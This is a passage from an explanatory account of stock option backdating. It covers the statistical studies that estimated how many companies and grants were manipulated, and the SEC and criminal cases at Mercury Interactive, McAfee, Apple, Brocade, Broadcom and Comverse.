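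If all 4,008 companies had chosen grant dates at random, about $4{,}008 \times 0.0005 = 2$ of them would have met the 0.05% cutoff. In fact, 141 did. The conventional 5% cutoff would have flagged about 200 honest companies, making the list nearly useless for identifying backdaters. Edelson and Whisenant first used a cutoff of 0.04%, which flagged 131 companies, and relaxed it to 0.05% after running control tests.

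Of the 141 companies, 49 had disclosed backdating and 92 had not, according to The D&O Diary's *What Options Backdating Again* (2009). In *Backdating Likely More Widespread* (2009), Mark Maremont of the Wall Street Journal described the 92 as never publicly linked to investigations or to restatements over backdating.

Luck cannot explain the 141 flagged companies as a group, since random grant dates would have produced only about two flags. But honest companies might cross the threshold more often than random dates would. If they did so ten times as often, about 20 of the 141 flags, or one in seven, would be false. Most of the list would still need another explanation, but nobody could tell from the probabilities alone which 20 companies to remove.

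A strict threshold also misses many companies. By then, shareholders had sued nearly 170 companies over backdating, according to The D&O Diary, more than three times the 49 disclosed cases on the list. Some of those companies may have been outside the sample or may never have backdated. Even so, a company's absence from the list is weak evidence that its dates were genuine. Companies with few grants are especially hard to catch, and a ranking like the Journal's could never have flagged a company with only one, because even a grant on the best day of the year has a 0.4% probability of occurring by chance. Extrapolating from the study's findings, Edelson told Maremont that only a third of the companies that backdated had been investigated or caught, which would leave at least 500 undisclosed.

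The undisclosed companies tended to be smaller than the ones that had come forward. Edelson and Whisenant took this as a sign that regulators and others had looked harder at large companies. They also reported that managers' grants showed signs of backdating much more often than outside directors' grants, the opposite of what the documents at Maxim had indicated.

The study named no companies, but its authors gave the Journal a list. Maremont compared the companies' grant dates with their share prices and named four that had not disclosed any backdating: Omnicom, Dress Barn, J.B. Hunt and United Rentals. At Dress Barn, a clothing retailer, top officials had received options at unusual low points in its share price five times between 1996 and 2002. Its finance chief, who had received options on two of those dates, said an internal review had satisfied the board and the auditors, partly on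 the basis of board minutes. J.B. Hunt said "no backdating occurred". United Rentals said a review with outside lawyers had found substantial evidence that its options were approved on their recorded dates. Omnicom had no comment.

Outsiders can't easily assess these replies. Minutes written at the time would be much better evidence of a grant date than any share price, but Dress Barn had not told shareholders about its review or published the minutes. Edelson and Whisenant called their findings "purely statistical" and did not claim to have legal proof against any company. According to Akin Gump's *Stock Option Backdating* (2009), they also had a consulting relationship with an undisclosed law firm. That is a reason to treat the list with some care, although they published the code for their test.

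The D&O Diary doubted that the study would lead to many lawsuits, because legal time limits had begun to run out and courts had mostly been sceptical of cases that relied on statistics alone, despite Chandler's ruling. Edelson had briefed the SEC a year earlier and given it a preliminary list of suspected companies. A spokesman told Maremont that the agency "appreciated the input", but would not say whether it had led to any enforcement action.

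## 2006–2010: estimates of how many grants were manipulated

Edelson and Whisenant needed a threshold so strict that it missed many backdaters. Estimating how common manipulation was is easier because it doesn't require identifying which grants were false. Researchers only need to know the average pattern for unmanipulated grants and how far the observed grants depart from it.

Heron and Lie estimated that 29% of companies had manipulated grants to top executives at some point between 1996 and 2005. Bebchuk, Grinstein and Peyer (2006), in *Lucky CEOs*, put the figure at about 12% for the same years.

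### Counting the missing falls

For each grant, Heron and Lie took the share's return over the 20 trading days after the grant date and subtracted its return over the 20 trading days ending on that date. If the price fell by 4% before the grant and rose by 5% after it, the difference is 9 percentage points. The difference should be negative about as often as positive when nobody has chosen the date for its price, but it will normally be positive when someone has picked a date at a low point.

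Suppose that companies manipulated a share $p$ of all grants and that every one of these has a positive difference. The honest grants, a share $1-p$, split evenly. All the negative differences then come from honest grants, so their share $q$ of the total is

$$q = 0.5\,(1-p), \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad p = 1-2q.$$

Among unscheduled, at-the-money grants made before the two-day rule, the share with a negative difference, $q$, was 38.5%, so the estimated share that were manipulated, $p$, was $1 - 2(0.385) = 23.0\%$. Of every 1,000 such grants, 385 had a negative difference. Honest grants should produce another 385 with a positive difference, which leaves an estimated 230 manipulated grants.

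Only the sign of each difference matters, so a few very large rebounds cannot determine the result. The full sample consisted of 39,888 grants to chief executives, presidents and chairmen at 7,774 companies. In a 2006 draft, Heron and Lie reported 17,222 negative differences, 22,623 positive ones and a few zeros, which makes $q$ 43.2% and $p$ 13.6%.

| Grants | Number | Estimated share manipulated | Margin of error (points) |
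|---|---|---|---|
| All | 39,888 | 13.6% | ±1.0 |
| Unscheduled, at the money, before the two-day rule | 13,828 | 23.0% | ±1.6 |
| Unscheduled, at the money, after the rule | 6,494 | 10.0% | ±2.4 |
| – filed on time | 5,002 | 7.0% | ±2.8 |
| – filed late | 1,492 | 19.9% | ±5.0 |
| Scheduled, within a day of the anniversary | 4,134 | 0.9% | ±3.0 |
| Filed within one day | 2,687 | 0.3% | ±3.8 |

The margins are 95% ranges calculated as if the grants were independent. The true margins are somewhat wider because grants at the same company or in the same month share some price movements.

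Late filers made 23% of the grants after the rule took effect but, on these figures, about 46% of the manipulated ones. Their manipulation rate was close to the rate for all companies before the rule, as one would expect if they had not changed their practices.

### Which way the errors push

The estimate assumes that honest grants split evenly between positive and negative differences. Heron and Lie tested this by replacing each grant date with a random date at the same company, three to six months earlier or later. Only 48% of these placebo dates had a positive difference. If the same is true of honest grants, 52% of them are negative and the formula becomes $p = 1 - q/0.52$. The estimate then rises from 13.6% to about 17% for all grants, and from 23% to 26% for unscheduled, at-the-money grants before the rule. The assumption of an even split therefore makes the published figures slightly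 too low.

Spring-loading and honest grants made after a fall in the price push the estimate up, which is why Heron and Lie wrote "backdated or manipulated" in their title. The effect appears small, since the estimate for grants filed within a day is 0.3%, but with only 2,687 such grants the true figure could easily be 3% or 4%. Using the placebo baseline of 52% would also raise this estimate to about 4%. Other practices may therefore contribute a little more than 0.3%, though still far less than 23%.

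The estimated share of manipulated grants was 0.9% for scheduled grants, close to the zero expected if their dates were fixed in advance. The estimate was −1.9% among those whose exercise price did not match the market price. A negative share is impossible, so the estimates for smaller groups are noisy. Heron and Lie also estimated a share of 6.7% for grants that had no predecessor a year earlier but had a successor on the same date a year later. Some of these were probably unscheduled grants whose convenient date the company reused the following year.

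The formula also assumes that every manipulated grant has a positive difference, which cannot be quite right. Suppose a share price rises by 15% in April and 5% in May, and at the end of May a committee looks back one month and picks the lowest price, at the start of May. The executive gains 5%, but the price rose more before the recorded date than after it, so the difference is negative and the grant looks honest. If only a share $h$ of manipulated grants have a positive difference, the correct formula is

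$$p = \frac{1-2q}{2h-1}.$$

With $h = 0.9$, the 23% becomes about 29%.

Heron and Lie tested whether a long window hides some manipulation by using grants where they knew how far back the company could have looked. A company that filed two days after the recorded date had at most two days of hindsight, so the natural comparison is between the two days before the grant and the two days after it. With this comparison, they estimated that 11.8% of these grants were manipulated, against 9.9% with the usual 20 days. For all other grants, the figures were 21.4% and 20.3%. The longer window gave lower estimates in both cases because unrelated price movements hid some of the manipulation. The 1.9-point gap among the two-day filers is small for a group of 2,866 grants, but in the expected direction.

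Two features of the data probably lower the estimate further. For 38% of the grants, the exercise price matched neither the closing price on the recorded date nor the one the day before, so Heron and Lie may have measured returns around the wrong day. They also counted all of a company's grants on one date as a single grant. Manipulation was more common when many people received options together, so the share of individual awards affected was probably higher than the share of dates. Most of the known errors make the estimate too low, and spring-loading and grants after price falls are the main reasons it might be too high.

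### From grants to companies

To estimate how many companies were involved, Heron and Lie averaged the return differences of each company's grants and applied the same formula to the averages. About 35.4% of the 7,774 averages were negative, which gives $1 - 2(0.354) = 29.2\%$, or about 2,270 companies. Random dates again gave slightly fewer positive averages than negative ones, so the formula's assumption of an even split is, if anything, conservative.

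Averaging makes it easy to miss a company that manipulated only occasionally. If one backdated grant has a difference of +10 points and four honest ones happen to add up to −15, the average is negative and the company looks honest. This lowers the estimate, perhaps by a lot. If only 80% of the manipulating companies had a positive average, the true figure would be 49%.

The estimated 13.6% of grants amounts to about 5,400, or 2.4 for each of the 2,270 companies estimated to have manipulated grants. The average company had about five grants in the sample. If every company had five and the manipulated ones were spread randomly, about half of all companies would have had at least one. The lower estimate of 29% suggests that some companies manipulated grants repeatedly, that the averages did not reveal many occasional offenders, or both.

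Heron and Lie estimated that 30.1% of companies manipulated grants before the two-day rule and 16.1% after it. They suggested that about half of the earlier offenders continued and very few others started afterward. That is plausible, but the formula does not identify which companies manipulated grants, and the two percentages come from sets of companies that only partly overlap.

The D&O Diary reports that Lie called the results "pretty scary" and that several colleagues he asked to check the numbers thought they were probably too low. It adds that the sample excluded grants to everyone below the top executives, such as new employees.

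### Grants on the lowest day of the month

Lucian Bebchuk, Yaniv Grinstein and Urs Peyer instead counted "lucky" grants, those dated on the day with the lowest share price of the calendar month, and subtracted the number expected if dates were random.

They studied about 19,000 unscheduled, at-the-money grants to chief executives. *Insider Luck*, Bebchuk's own account in Harvard Magazine, reports that 12% were "lucky" grants, made at the lowest price of the month, while only 4% were made at the highest. The share of lucky grants was 15% before the two-day rule and 8% after it. About 1,150 of the lucky grants were due to timing, or roughly half according to PLANSPONSOR's *Study Finds Backdated Options-Corporate Governance Link*.

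These figures imply that about 6% of all grants fell on the lowest-priced day of the month by chance. A month has about 21 trading days, so a random date would have the lowest price about 4.8% of the time if each month had only one such day. The 6% rate is higher probably because two or more days shared the lowest price in some months.

The 1,150 grants went to about 850 chief executives at about 720 companies, or 12% of the companies studied. The researchers estimated that another 550 grants were made at the second- or third-lowest price of the month because of timing. Backdating a grant to the month's low was worth, on average, more than 20% of the grant's reported value, and raised the chief executive's total reported pay for the year by more than 10%.

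A low rank alone does not show whether somebody used hindsight or inside information. Three further results favoured hindsight:

- Companies chose the lowest day much more often than the second-lowest, even when the two prices differed by less than 1%, which is too little for an insider to foresee reliably.
- Grants reported in the month they were made were less likely to be lucky than those reported later, as the filing-lag tests would predict.
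- Companies also favoured days on which the whole market was low, which agrees with Lie's result on predicted returns.

### Lucky grants to outside directors

Outside directors are supposed to supervise executives' pay, and many received options themselves. In *Lucky Directors*, Bebchuk and colleagues examined about 29,000 occasions when companies granted options to outside directors. About 9% fell on the day with the month's lowest stock price. The researchers attributed about 800 of these grant events to timing and linked them to about 460 companies (7% of the total) and 1,400 directors.

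*Lucky CEOs and Lucky Directors* (2010), the article that combined the two papers, gives reasons to doubt that directors innocently received options on whatever date somebody had chosen for the executives. According to its summary, timing also affected directors' grants made on days when no executive received any. These grants were more likely to be lucky if the chief executive had received a lucky grant in the same year or the year before. A chief executive's own grant was also more likely to be lucky when the independent directors received options on the same day.

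The directors may not have known, since an executive who wanted a cooperative board could have arranged good dates for its members without telling them. But directors with lucky grants still had a reason not to ask about dates. The lower rate among directors also agrees with Edelson and Whisenant's finding.

### Why one method finds 12% of companies and the other 29%

The 29% estimate uses a much broader definition than the 12% estimate. The 12% covers companies that gave their chief executive at least one grant at the lowest price of a calendar month because of timing. The 29% covers companies whose stock did better after the recorded dates of grants to top executives than before them, for any reason other than chance.

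A company can backdate a grant without choosing the day with the lowest price of a calendar month. Suppose a committee meets on 14 June, looks back 20 trading days and picks 28 May, the day with the lowest price in that period. If the price was even lower on 6 May, the grant is not lucky under Bebchuk's definition, although the committee used hindsight. The return difference may well detect it. Bebchuk's definition can also miss backdating when someone deliberately picks the second-lowest price to look less suspicious, or has only two days to choose from.

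A calendar-month window exactly matched the practice at some companies. According to Heron and Lie's draft, Microsoft chose grant dates from within a particular calendar month between 1992 and 1999. Other companies chose dates from within a quarter.

In the same draft, Heron and Lie ranked their own grants by price within the month and compared the number on the lowest day with the average for the fifth- to fifteenth-lowest days. The excess was 8.7% of grants before the two-day rule and 3.6% after it. The average weighted by number of grants is about 7%, roughly half the 13.6% estimated from return differences. The 8.7% figure is also close to the 9% implied by Bebchuk's numbers (15% minus a chance rate of about 6%). Most of the disagreement therefore seems to come from what each team counted rather than from the data.

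The broader measure also picks up more grants that were not backdated, such as spring-loaded grants and honestly dated grants that followed price falls. But data from prompt filers suggest that these are too rare to explain the 17-point gap. The 12% is best read as a fairly firm estimate of one form of manipulation, and the 29% as a less precise estimate of all forms, at least for grants to top executives.

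Both estimates, about 720 companies on the narrow measure and 2,270 on the broad one, are well above the number that came under public suspicion. Heron and Lie cite a Glass Lewis count of 257 companies that had announced internal reviews or faced federal investigations by March 2007. They expected most of the others to escape detection, because outsiders did not know how far back each company had looked for a low price, and the lowest price might fall at the edge of that period, leaving no V-shaped price pattern around the grant date.

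### Which companies manipulated more

Heron and Lie estimated that, before the two-day rule, technology companies manipulated 32.0% of their unscheduled, at-the-money grants and other companies 20.1%. But other companies made about three times as many of these grants, so they still accounted for about two-thirds of the manipulated ones. The University of Michigan reports that Narayanan and Seyhun also found the practice most common in technology. Bebchuk and colleagues estimated that more than 80% of timed grants came from firms outside the "new economy", and they found more lucky grants than chance would predict in each of twelve industries. Press coverage had exaggerated how concentrated backdating was in Silicon Valley.

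The estimated share of manipulated grants also varied with company size. It was 23.1% for companies worth less than $100 million, 27.0% for those worth between $100 million and $1 billion, and 15.4% for larger ones. The estimated share was also higher at companies that had been public for only a few years and at those making large grants.

The estimated rate of manipulation rose with share volatility, from 13.6% in the least volatile group to 26.2% in the middle group and 29.0% in the most volatile. Hindsight is more valuable when share prices are volatile. Volatile companies were also less likely to put their grants on a fixed schedule, perhaps because they had more to lose by doing so.

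The evidence that volatility itself mattered is weaker than Heron and Lie's summary implies. They ran one regression on the size of the return difference and another on whether it was positive. Volatility was strongly significant in the first, but larger price swings almost inevitably produce larger return differences. The second regression measures how often companies manipulated grants, and there the effect of volatility was indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.72) after controlling for industry, size, age and other traits. Volatile companies did manipulate more grants, but possibly because so many of them were young technology companies.

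Comparisons within companies give better evidence that people responded to the rewards. Bebchuk and colleagues found that a given chief executive's grant was more likely to be priced at the month's low when that low was further below the month's median price. A company that picked the low out of habit would have done so just as often when the gap was small.

Auditors made only a modest difference. After the two-day rule, the estimated share of manipulated grants ranged from 3.7% for clients of PricewaterhouseCoopers to 13.2% for clients of smaller firms. With controls, only PricewaterhouseCoopers differed significantly from the rest (p = 0.014). However, Heron and Lie tested six groups of auditors, and if there were no real differences, the chance of at least one p-value that low would be about 8%. The odds of filing late were also about 47% higher for clients of smaller auditors, and late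 filing was associated with manipulation.

But every large audit firm also had clients with manipulated grants. The chip maker Micrel set the exercise price of its options at the lowest stock price in the 30 days after it approved a grant, and alleged in a 2003 lawsuit that Deloitte had approved this particularly generous arrangement.

### Were weak boards to blame?

Bebchuk and colleagues found that lucky grants were more common when a board lacked a majority of independent directors and when the chief executive had served longer. An independent compensation committee made no difference unless its members included a large outside shareholder. An independent majority on the board helped only if the independent directors had not received lucky grants themselves.

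Heron and Lie did not find the same link. They tested the chief executive's tenure, an index of takeover defences and several other measures of governance, and none was reliably significant. But these data existed only for the largest companies, which cut the sample by about 75%, and Heron and Lie did not test whether the board had an independent majority.

In *Essays on top management and corporate behavior*, Wu (2010) found that manipulation was more common at companies with fewer takeover defences, which are usually considered better governed. Wu studied 6,836 grants at large and medium-sized companies and treated a grant as manipulated if its abnormal return difference was in the top tenth. But volatile shares will land in the top tenth more often even if no grant is manipulated, so this measure partly picks out volatile companies. When Wu counted all positive differences instead, most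 of the results disappeared. The thesis is therefore weak evidence that good governance encouraged backdating, though it suggests that the link between weak governance and manipulation depends on how one measures each.

Holman Jenkins, a Wall Street Journal columnist, argued that backdating was a sensible, tax-efficient substitute for other pay. If so, executives with lucky grants should have received less pay in other forms. Bebchuk and colleagues found that they received more, even after controlling for the company's size and performance and the executive's tenure. This finding weakens his argument but does not refute it, because a board that valued an executive unusually highly might have paid more in every form while still using backdating to replace some salary.

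A critic writing in *Lucky CEOs and Directors* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2006) accepted the data but thought the important question was whether backdating amounted to theft. The critic agreed that, if it did, the link with weak boards was a reason to fix those boards. Price data cannot show whether backdating was theft, because that depends on what the directors knew and had agreed to pay.

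## 2003–2017: what company files and the courts showed

In 2003, a year before Lie sent the SEC his paper, the agency described options priced with hindsight in a public complaint against the software company Peregrine Systems. Peregrine had inflated its revenue on a huge scale, and only one paragraph of the complaint (SEC, 2003) dealt with its options.

At each quarterly meeting, Peregrine's board approved only the total number of options the company could grant before the next meeting. The company allocated the options to employees during the quarter without setting an exercise price. On the day after the next meeting, its stock administrator looked for the lowest share price between the two meetings and made that the exercise price. The SEC treated the day of this search as the measurement date and put the unrecorded expense at about $90 million.

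This method didn't require anyone to forge a document. According to the SEC, Peregrine's outside auditors at the time knew how it priced its options. The practice apparently came to light only because investigators went through the accounts after the revenue fraud collapsed in April 2002.

Files from other companies contain much more deception. Most of the details come from SEC complaints, which the defendants usually settled without admitting or denying the allegations.

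### Papers signed late under an earlier date

Anyone who chose a date in hindsight needed the directors' signatures on a document bearing that date. Securities lawyers told Forelle and Bandler about two ways of getting those signatures. At one company, somebody seemed to have picked a favourable past date and asked the directors to approve it retroactively, perhaps counting on them not to notice. At another, it seemed that either the directors had approved papers with the date left blank or somebody had altered the dates afterwards. A date filled in later is hard to detect because the signatures are genuine.

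Mercury Interactive, a Californian software company, relied mainly on written consents, which are resolutions that directors sign separately instead of voting at a meeting. Lawyers often date them "as of" an earlier day. This is harmless if the directors made the decision on that day and are only recording it later. According to the SEC (2007), Mercury's directors had made no decision on the "as of" dates.

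An SEC inquiry prompted Mercury to investigate itself. In November 2005, it reported 49 instances in which the stated grant date differed from the actual one, and its chief executive, finance chief and general counsel lost their jobs, according to *Senior Managers Lose Jobs Over Option Grant Date Practices* (2005). The SEC later listed 45 backdated grants, covering every grant Mercury made to executives and employees between 1997 and April 2002. Mercury's count may be higher because its review covered about a decade.

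The table gives six of the SEC's 45, with prices adjusted for share splits:

| Claimed date | Actual date | Price on claimed date | Price on actual date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 January 1999 | 9 March 1999 | $12.03 | $17.50 |
| 20 April 1999 | 2 August 1999 | $11.81 | $21.72 |
| 15 July 1999 | 9 November 1999 | $18.25 | $48.28 |
| 23 May 2000 | 16 May 2000 | $65.20 | $84.50 |
| 1 October 2001 | 12 February 2002 | $18.74 | $36.43 |
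| 22 January 2002 | 12 February 2002 | $29.29 | $36.43 |

The median gap across the full list is about seven weeks, and the longest is more than four months. The May 2000 grant was forward-dated. Its recorded date was a week after the board approved it, by which time the stock price had dropped by almost a quarter.

### What gave Mercury's dates away

The best evidence came from routine messages about the grants. On 5 February 1999, Mercury prepared summaries of its executives' past grants for Amnon Landan, the chief executive. They listed none for 1999. On 6 March, Sharlene Abrams, the finance chief, left a message on his home answering machine reminding him that the grants needed finalising because the SEC forms reporting them were overdue. Two days later, they looked back for a date with a low share price. By 9 March, at least two members of the compensation committee had agreed to the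 grant by telephone. Mercury reported that it had made the grant on 21 January, when the share price was at its lowest of the year so far, which put the options $6.4 million in the money.

The next grant left even clearer evidence. On 5 May 1999, the stock-option administrator emailed Abrams to ask, "what is the date for the April grant going to be?" She had provisionally entered 7 April. In late June, an officer in Israel asked to add an employee to the April grant, and in July Abrams agreed. The final approval came on 2 August, but the company dated the grant 20 April, when the share price was little more than half the August price.

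In January 2002, the executives backdated the same grant twice. On 7 January, somebody at Mercury created a consent dated 3 December 2001. A computer file's creation date can expose this kind of mismatch. Landan and Douglas Smith, who had replaced Abrams, signed the consent around 10 January at a price of $29.94. When the share price began to fall, they held the grant back. Mercury announced its earnings on 22 January, and the shares jumped the next day. Late that night, the general counsel, Susan Skaer, wrote that the executives had "locked" on the previous day's closing price of $29.29. The stock option committee approved the grant around 1 February, when the shares closed at $38.62.

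A colleague asked Smith whether the options had been approved. He replied that they had been approved since early January, adding, "We were just waiting on price". That put the approval before the recorded date, but under APB 25 a grant without a price was not yet settled.

Mercury's executives also backdated the exercise of options, according to the SEC. A low market price on the exercise date reduces the executive's income tax on the gain. An earlier exercise date also starts the one-year wait for the lower capital gains rate. Because Mercury lent the executives the money to exercise, they made no upfront payment that might have established the true date. The SEC alleged that Landan understated his gains by more than $18 million through three such exercises. It also alleged that he and Abrams sometimes backdated both the grant and the exercise of the same options.

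Mercury paid a $28 million penalty to the SEC, which put the company's unrecorded expense at more than $258 million. The company settled with its shareholders for $117.5 million, then a record for a backdating case, according to JURIST's *Mercury settles stock option backdating cases for record $117.5M* (2007).

### A database entry at McAfee

Kent Roberts, former general counsel of the security software company McAfee, received 20,000 options from its compensation committee on 14 February 2000, at an exercise price of $29.63. The SEC alleged that later that year, after the share price had fallen, he secretly changed the grant date in a computer system to 14 April, which lowered the exercise price to $19.75. According to CFO magazine, prosecutors alleged that he told the company's controller to make the change. Although the new date was later than the true one, someone had still allegedly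 chosen it by looking at past prices.

According to the SEC, McAfee learned of the change in May 2006, when Roberts told its chief executive and two other directors during an internal investigation. Neither the SEC nor the prosecutors proved their case against Roberts in court.

The SEC also compared emails with minutes. On 15 January 2002, McAfee's committee granted the chief executive 420,000 options, and Roberts wrote that day that the price was the day's close of $27.19. After the market closed the next day, he wrote that they should use the new close of $25.43. His minutes of the 15 January meeting recorded that the committee had directed a grant for 16 January at that day's closing price. A committee could legitimately have decided this in advance, so the minutes alone would not have looked suspicious. McAfee later moved the grant date back to 15 January, and the difference in price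 was worth $739,200 in total.

### The Apple board meeting that never took place

In January 2001, Apple was preparing a grant of 4.8 million options to six executives. On 30 January, according to the SEC, its general counsel, Nancy Heinen, emailed the chief executive, Steve Jobs, a list of the month's closing prices and suggested using 10 January. They settled on 17 January, when the price was $16.81. Heinen then had a consent drafted for the directors to sign, with that "effective date". They had returned their signed copies by 7 February, when the shares closed at $20.75. Apple should have recorded an expense of about $18.9 million.

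The other grant was for Jobs. Apple's board awarded him 7.5 million options on 29 August 2001, at $17.83, but he objected to the vesting schedule, and negotiations lasted until 18 December. By then the share price was $21.01. Heinen had sent the committee's chair three months of closing prices and recommended a day on which the committee had held a telephone call. They chose 19 October, at $18.30, so Apple avoided recording another $20.3 million in expenses.

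However, a compensation committee telephone call was not a board decision. In January 2002, Heinen's staff prepared minutes of a "Special Meeting" of the board on 19 October, which the SEC said never took place. Heinen signed the minutes, along with a certificate stating that she had attested to the grant on 2 November, about two months before the certificate was created. Somebody also removed references to the August grant from two sets of earlier minutes, one of which the board had already approved with the reference included. The earlier versions, and the emails listing old prices, contradicted the official record.

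Price tests could easily have missed both grants, because someone who cares how a date will look can give up part of the gain and leave a much weaker statistical pattern. January's lowest close was $14.875 on 2 January, well below the chosen price, so Bebchuk's count of grants at the month's lowest price would not have included the January grant. Heinen had explicitly wanted to avoid the impression that the board had favoured insiders before the Macworld trade show. For Jobs's grant, she wanted a price close to the August one and a date that fitted a committee call.

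Apple found wrong dates on 6,428 grants and recorded $105 million in extra expense. The SEC took no action against the company, partly because Apple had reported the problem promptly and cooperated. The SEC charged Heinen and the former finance chief, Fred Anderson, but not Jobs. Heinen settled for $2.2 million and Anderson for about $3.5 million. Anderson said he had explained the accounting consequences to Jobs in January 2001, according to Fortune's *SEC sees Apple backdating as one-woman fraud spree* (2007), while Apple maintained that Jobs had not understood them.

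### The five companies with improbable odds

The Journal's March 2006 article gave odds for executives at five companies. Investigators later found or alleged misdated options at all of them.

| Company | Findings | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| ACS | The company's review found dates chosen with hindsight | Rich's successor and the finance chief resigned in November 2006 |
| Brooks Automation | The company restated its accounts over misdated options | The SEC charged Therrien in 2007 and settled with Brooks in 2008 |
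| Comverse | Two former executives pleaded guilty in 2006 | Alexander fled, then pleaded guilty in 2016 |
| UnitedHealth | Outside lawyers concluded that many grants were probably backdated | McGuire left; he and the company paid large settlements |
| Vitesse | The company's review found backdating | The SEC charged the company, Tomasetta and three others in 2010; a criminal trial of Tomasetta ended without a verdict |

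At Brooks, the evidence of backdating was Therrien's June 2000 report to the SEC, which left out the grant dated 31 May. Vitesse's finance chief, Yatin Mody, told Forelle and Bandler that minutes documented the approval dates, but declined to provide the minutes. He later pleaded guilty to criminal charges.

Five out of five is a strong result, but it would occur about one time in 20 even if only 55% of companies with such patterns had misdated options. The five were also extreme cases, and the SEC was already examining some of them. The result is weak evidence about the milder patterns that Edelson and Whisenant flagged, most of which never led to a public investigation. The confirmation also did not always cover the particular grants used to calculate the odds. It was strongest at Comverse, where executives admitted to the fraud in court. McGuire settled without admitting or denying the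 SEC's allegations.

UnitedHealth paid by far the most. *Bosses' Pay* (Maremont and Forelle, 2006) reported that McGuire gave up about $200 million in options when he resigned, and that the company expected to reduce its past earnings by as much as $1.7 billion. In 2007, McGuire agreed to a $468 million settlement with the SEC, much of it in surrendered options. The following year, UnitedHealth agreed to pay shareholders $895 million, and McGuire added $30 million.

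By December 2006, Maremont and Forelle had counted at least 130 companies under investigation and more than 60 executives and directors who had lost their jobs, including 17 chief executives. The Glass Lewis count of 257 companies three months later is larger partly because it includes companies that had only announced an internal review. Some reviews found no problems. The oil-services company Nabors, whose chief executive had received several grants at monthly or quarterly lows, said its legal department had found no irregularities. It showed the Journal internal documents, some of which supported its account.

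### Brocade: convicted twice

Gregory Reyes ran the networking company Brocade and acted as a "committee of one" that could grant options on dates of his choosing, according to the prosecutors' account in CRN's *Ex-Brocade Execs Charged With Fraud*. The backdated options in his case went to employees. Brocade later cut its reported income for 1999 to 2001 by $304 million and paid the SEC a $7 million penalty.

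A jury convicted Reyes in August 2007. He had argued that he relied in good faith on the finance department's paperwork, according to Ninth Circuit Blog's *Case o' The Week* (2009). What the finance staff knew was important because, if they had known about the old dates and still approved the accounts, Reyes could more plausibly have believed the accounts were correct.

The prosecutor told the jury that the finance department had not known about the backdating. But senior finance officials had told the FBI that they had, according to SEC Actions' *The Reyes Decision*, and the SEC had filed charges on that basis. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, therefore threw out Reyes's conviction in *United States v. Reyes* (2009). It upheld the conviction of Stephanie Jensen, the former head of human resources, but overturned her sentence, according to the ABA Journal.

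A second jury convicted Reyes in 2010 of securities fraud, falsifying the company's records and making false statements to its auditors. Reyes again alleged misconduct by the prosecutors, but this time the appeals court found no evidence of it, according to Justia's *United States v. Reyes* (2011). *Reyes' backdating conviction stands* (Roemer, 2011) reported that the court upheld his sentence of 18 months in prison and a $15 million fine. In the SEC's separate civil case, Reyes had to pay a $550,000 penalty and could not serve as an officer or director of a public company for ten years.

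### Broadcom, McAfee and Comverse

The chip maker Broadcom had one of the largest restatements, about $2.2 billion, but the criminal cases against its executives collapsed. In 2008, prosecutors charged Henry Nicholas, a co-founder and former chief executive, and William Ruehle, the former finance chief. The other co-founder, Henry Samueli, pleaded guilty to making a false statement to the SEC. In December 2009, during Ruehle's trial, Judge Cormac Carney found that the government had intimidated and improperly influenced three witnesses critical to the defence. He had already thrown out Samueli's plea, and he now dismissed the options charges against Ruehle and Nicholas, so no jury ever decided whether the executives had committed fraud. Carney also thought the accounting rules had been unclear.

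In October 2008, jurors acquitted Roberts of McAfee on two counts of mail fraud and could not agree on a third count, of falsifying records. According to ABA Journal's *Jurors Acquitted Ex-McAfee GC in Backdating Case Because of Intent Issues*, juror William West said that Roberts had gone along with the new date, but that nothing in the emails showed he had initiated a scheme to defraud the company. Roberts had never exercised the options. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel advised against a retrial, and the prosecutors dropped the remaining count. The SEC later dropped its lawsuit too.

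Roberts argued that McAfee had made him a scapegoat. The D&O Diary's *Acquitted Options Backdating Scapegoat Seeks Revenge* (2009) reports that Patel called the late delivery of some documents to the defence "outrageous". Roberts's lawyers said the delay was part of a pattern in which McAfee released information selectively to blame him. The verdict did not vindicate the company's dates, because McAfee had reduced its past earnings by $137 million over wrong dates on nearly 53 million options, of which Roberts's disputed grant was a tiny part.

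The SEC alleged that Kobi Alexander, the chief executive of Comverse, backdated options and helped create a secret reserve of them by granting them to fictitious employees. He left the United States in 2006, shortly before prosecutors charged him, and spent about a decade in Namibia fighting extradition. Comverse's former finance chief and general counsel both pleaded guilty in 2006. Shareholders later obtained a $225 million settlement, including $60 million from Alexander. He returned in August 2016 and pleaded guilty to one count of securities fraud, and in February 2017 a judge in Brooklyn sentenced him to 30 months in prison.

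### Why intent was harder to prove than a false date

To show that a grant date is false, an investigator needs only one reliable record of a later decision, such as an email in which someone asks what the date should be. Showing fraud also requires evidence of what a particular person knew and intended. Several people usually handled a grant, and each could say that somebody else understood the accounting. Criminal prosecutors had to prove knowledge and intent beyond reasonable doubt, while the SEC, in civil cases, had only to show that they were more likely than not.

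The SEC could also bring charges that did not require intent. In its Apple complaint, it accused Heinen of deliberate fraud but said that Anderson "should have" recognised the problem with the executives' grant. It charged him under antifraud provisions that can cover negligence. Carelessness alone would not have been enough to prove criminal fraud.

Emailing colleagues a list of old share prices was strong evidence of backdating, but doing it so openly suggested that the sender may not have believed it was a crime. Forged minutes were harder to explain innocently. Evidence that somebody knew the rules was also valuable. Abrams had written in 2000 that backdating to get a lower price "is illegal and causes a charge to earnings". In 1998, Mercury's shareholders had rejected a plan allowing some discounted options, by 56% to 43%. The board discussed their objection in March 1999, the month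 Landan and Abrams allegedly picked the January date.

The auditors gave some executives a better defence. Peregrine's auditors reportedly knew about its method, and Micrel claimed that Deloitte had approved its pricing. An auditor's approval did not entitle a company to mislead its shareholders, but an executive whose accounting firm had not objected could reasonably doubt that the practice was fraudulent. For the same reason, a court overturned a conviction over the prosecutor's false statement about Brocade's finance department.

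Companies could also dispute when a grant was complete. Rich said that ACS dated its grants on the day the committee authorised them, "or within a day or so". Such delays can come from sloppy paperwork without anyone choosing a price. Jobs's grant was harder to date. The board had settled the number of options and the exercise price on 29 August, and under APB 25 those two terms fixed the measurement date. But the parties were still negotiating the vesting schedule, and the SEC dated the grant to 18 December, when they agreed on the schedule.

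Heinen planned to argue that she had forward-dated the options and thought this was lawful, according to ABA Journal's *Surprise Statement, Gutsy Defense in Apple Case*. That argument has some force for the Jobs grant, which was dated in October, after the August approval, when the price was higher, but it does not explain the minutes of a meeting that never happened. Because Heinen settled, no court ruled on the argument.

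### What directors, lawyers and auditors missed

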